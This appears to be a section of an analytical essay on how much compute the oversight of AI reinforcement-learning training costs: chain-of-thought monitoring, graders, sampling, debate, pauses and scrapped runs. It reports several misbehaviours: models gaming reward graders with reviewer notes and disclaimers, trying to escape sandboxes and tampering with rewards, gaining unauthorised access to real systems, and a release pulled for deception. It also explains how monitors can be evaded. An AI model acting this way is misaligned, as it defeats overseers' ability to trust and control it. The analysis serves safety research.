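Reading is only worthwhile if the overseer can recognise problems, which depends partly on whether the policy's chain of thought reveals what the policy is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) calls this property monitorability and warns that changes in training methods, data or scale might damage it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested earlier reports that monitorability improves by itself early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, including its diversity, so a developer can't count on it happening by itself.

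A developer may therefore have to spend more on compute to get readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to run a smaller model at a higher reasoning effort. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more inference compute to match a larger model's performance, which OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax". This extra compute goes to running the model, so its cost doesn't appear directly in s(k − 1). Training the smaller model on longer rollouts as well would raise the cost of reinforcement learning, though the smaller model would be cheaper to pretrain.

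Keeping the reasoning honest also means not penalising bad intentions in the chain of thought, because a model trained hard against such a penalty can learn to hide its intentions and continue to cheat. Leaving the penalty out takes no compute, but the developer may need other training that uses more compute to get the same improvement in behaviour.

The more serious problem with relying on reading is that k may rise along with s. Anthropic wrote in a later assessment of its 2026 security incidents that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking during reinforcement learning get harder as models advance. OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If a developer moves from parity to an 85 percent share and needs a k of 2 instead of 1.25, its overhead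 rises from 12.5 to 85 percent of the total, mostly because of the higher k.

Debate is one method researchers have proposed for cases where plain reading fails. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and co-authors trained language models to debate questions about a text that the judge could not see in full, and the judge's answers became more accurate as the debaters improved. This is encouraging, but they did not use the debates to reward another model in a large run. Nobody yet knows whether debate is worth a k of 2 or more in such a run.

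### Graders that developers already pay for

Developers have adopted large graders because they improve the model, so it seems unfair to count them as a cost of oversight. At parity, a trained grader with a k of 3 raises the total enough that a separate overseer that reads every rollout falls from 12.5 to 6 percent of it, but the overseer still needs just as many chips.

A real saving in compute requires the grader to do some of the overseer's work. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in December 2024, comes close. During reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the written safety rules but not the chain of thought scores the policy's answers, and the score becomes part of the reward. If the answer makes up a tenth of the rollout, a judge the same size as the policy adds 0.2N FLOP per rollout token by reading it, so k is 1.025.

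A grader can't fully replace a monitor if it isn't allowed to see the model's reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for developers to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. A monitor has to read that reasoning, which usually makes up most of a reasoning model's rollout. Even if the developer uses the same network for both jobs, monitoring still requires a separate pass over the reasoning.

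A policy learns to exploit the grader that sets its reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. A grader that rewarded those disclaimers could hardly have flagged them as a problem. So I think this reply works for schemes that improve the reward itself, but much less well for independent monitoring.

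### What a sample can catch

Checking only a tenth of the rollouts with the overseer that writes and trains lowers k, the factor by which oversight multiplies post-training compute, from 3 to 1.2. When pretraining and post-training use equal compute, this reduces the overhead from 100 percent to 10 percent of what total training compute would be without oversight.

How well sampling works depends on what the developer is looking for. Anthropic found that flawed training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, especially those that let a model cheat or can't be solved without cheating. Such a flaw affects many rollouts from the same environment, so the developer can find it without reading them all. If the policy cheats in 30 percent of an environment's rollouts, reading five of them gives an 83 percent chance of finding at least one case, and reading ten gives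 a 97 percent chance.

Finding these environments seems quite valuable. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that monitoring or review had found to be hackable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. If those environments had been using 10 percent of the rollouts and teaching nothing useful, fixing them would have freed enough compute to run an overseer with a k of 1.11.

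Reviewers' time limited that review more than compute did, because a person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment and Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Neither s nor k includes the cost of employing more reviewers.

Sampling works badly for rare actions that do harm the first time they happen. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training. If agents with internet access produced as many rollouts, and one in 100,000 attacked an outside system, there would be about 53 attacks. A developer who reviewed a random tenth of the rollouts would find about five of them, and only after they had happened.

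Anthropic's incidents fit this description, although they happened during evaluations rather than training. In July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, because an outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them before the tool call runs. It now also runs a version in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, modified in ways meant to avoid rewarding the model for evading the classifier.

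OpenAI's system combines the two approaches. The classifiers cover every token, and the investigators run only on what the classifiers flag. The investigators take much more compute, so this is probably why the system's overhead is so low. By the FLOP rule, a policy-sized overseer that read every token would use as much compute as generation, five times the overhead OpenAI estimates.

### Final runs and the rest of research compute

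The added cost is also a smaller percentage than the table shows if developers measure it against their whole research budget. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took between 9.6 percent of that budget at OpenAI and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. At parity, doubling the cost of post-training in those runs would add about 5 percent to OpenAI's spending, 6 percent to Z.ai's and 11 percent to MiniMax's. OpenAI spent about $5 billion, so its increase, 4.8 percent before rounding, would be roughly $240 million.

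MiniMax's figure is high partly because of its Hailuo video models. Without them, final runs would make up about 12 percent of its spending, although this is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not also subtract the research behind those models. The estimates are in dollars. Final runs would make up a larger share of FLOP because they tend to use chips more efficiently than experiments do.

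This reply assumes that developers oversee only their final runs, but they have to test a new scheme in experiments first, and an experimental model can also attack something. OpenAI's monitoring requirement covers all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations above a certain capability, whether or not the model is meant for release. Suppose a quarter of OpenAI's other research compute went to post-training of that kind, and a scheme with a k of 2 covered all of it. The increase in research spending would then be

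0.096 × 0.5 + 0.904 × 0.25 = 0.274,

or 27 percent instead of 5. The quarter is only an assumption, but experiments clearly can't be left out of the calculation if the scheme applies to them.

A final run is also harder to delay than most experiments. A developer can cancel a few experiments to free up budget for an overseer without delaying its next model. But if the overseer makes the final run longer, the model comes out later, even if that run is a small part of the annual budget.

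### Lost performance and lost time

Instead of paying more, a developer could keep the post-training budget fixed and accept a weaker model. If oversight multiplies the cost of reinforcement learning by k, the same budget buys only 1/k as much of it. On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in compute added about 33 points on AIME, so the loss is about 16.5 × log₁₀ k points.

A developer could also wait until it has enough compute to run the full training with oversight. While post-training is small, the wait might depend on how fast reinforcement learning compute grows, which was about tenfold every four months from o1 to o3. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, the developer has to wait for its total compute to grow, which Epoch AI estimated at about fourfold a year. Oversight that doubles post-training compute would then raise the total by half, and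 at fourfold annual growth the developer would wait 3.5 months for that increase.

| Cost factor | Points lost on AIME with a fixed budget | Delay at tenfold growth every four months | Delay at parity, with the total growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 months | 1.0 month |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.2 months | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 7.9 | 1.9 months | 6.0 months |

As long as the log-linear pattern holds, a developer that halves its reinforcement learning compute loses about 5 points whether post-training was 1 percent of the total or 50 percent. But avoiding that loss takes more compute as the share rises. When the share is 1 percent, restoring the missing compute takes only 1 percent of the total, and the developer would be foolish not to do it. At a 50 percent share it takes 50 percent, which makes cutting corners on oversight much more tempting.

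As an intermediate choice at parity, a developer could keep the total fixed and cut both stages by a third. It would lose about 3 AIME points from the cut to reinforcement learning, plus whatever the smaller pretraining run loses. AIME points are only a guide to how much oversight matters, because leading models now answer nearly every AIME question correctly. The calculation also assumes that a scheme doesn't improve performance, although better rewards could make the same amount of training more useful.

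A delay of 3.5 months is substantial by Hubinger's standard of training competitiveness, which is whether a developer can use a safer method without losing its lead. OpenAI released o3 only about four months after the full version of o1. The one-month delay for a k of 1.25 looks much easier to accept, and OpenAI's monitoring would take one to three weeks. If rivals adopt the same scheme, none of them loses ground to the others. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has made this argument for common safety standards, saying they would keep companies that take more precautions from falling behind.

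### Pauses, rollbacks and discarded runs

Some of the largest costs of oversight in 2026 came from what developers did after finding a problem. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its research models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then examined each workload before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its large frontier run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

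OpenAI hasn't said how many chips stood idle. Total compute that grows fourfold a year grows by 5.5 percent in two weeks. If the pause delayed everything by two weeks, it set progress back as much as a scheme with a k of 1.11 would at parity. The delay could have been shorter, since other work continued, or longer, since the largest run stayed on hold for more than two weeks.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It told Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Earlier in August, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The two positions are compatible because Anthropic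 stopped only some environments, but the pauses show that adding safeguards late can still interrupt training.

Anthropic had already accepted other delays before the summer. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after noticing the notes to the reviewer, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. If the full run took 60 days, repeating three of them gives a k of 1.05. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software and tested the environments. The freeze delayed new environments but need not have stopped training. At one point Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It has not published a compute figure for any of these measures.

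Discarding a finished model costs much more. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning runs. Reusing the base saves the cost of pretraining, but if the next run is as large as the discarded one, OpenAI pays for post-training twice (k = 2). The extra run would have been a trivial expense at InstructGPT's share, but at parity it would add half the original training cost. Nobody outside OpenAI knows Astra's share, but the higher the share, the more a developer saves by catching a problem early in the run.

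The savings from stopping bad runs early are a good argument for continuous monitoring. Suppose a scheme with a k of 1.05, which adds 5% to the cost of post-training, lets a developer stop a bad run halfway instead of at the end. If we ignore the value of the rest of the run, each bad run stopped saves half the cost of post-training. The scheme then pays for itself if it stops more than about one bad run for every ten runs monitored.

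OpenAI has since proposed a more formal check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models, so that they can remove its influence. Writing the documents takes almost no compute, but if a grader turns out to be misaligned, the developer may have to repeat every run that relied on it.

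Under the guidelines, a run should also pause automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. False alarms could then take up more chip time than the monitor. If they stop a run for two hours a day, training takes 24/22 times as long, so k is 1.09 in chip time. That is slightly higher than the k for having a second model, as large as the policy, read every rollout.

Containment adds further costs that don't grow in proportion to the rollouts. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes offline environments for training and evaluation, and high-compute tests in which OpenAI's strongest models tried to escape. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was recommending that developers train frontier models without live internet access. It acknowledged that the new requirements slow model releases, but didn't say by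 how much. InfoCom reports that OpenAI also said pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had hurt its competitive position. Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents.
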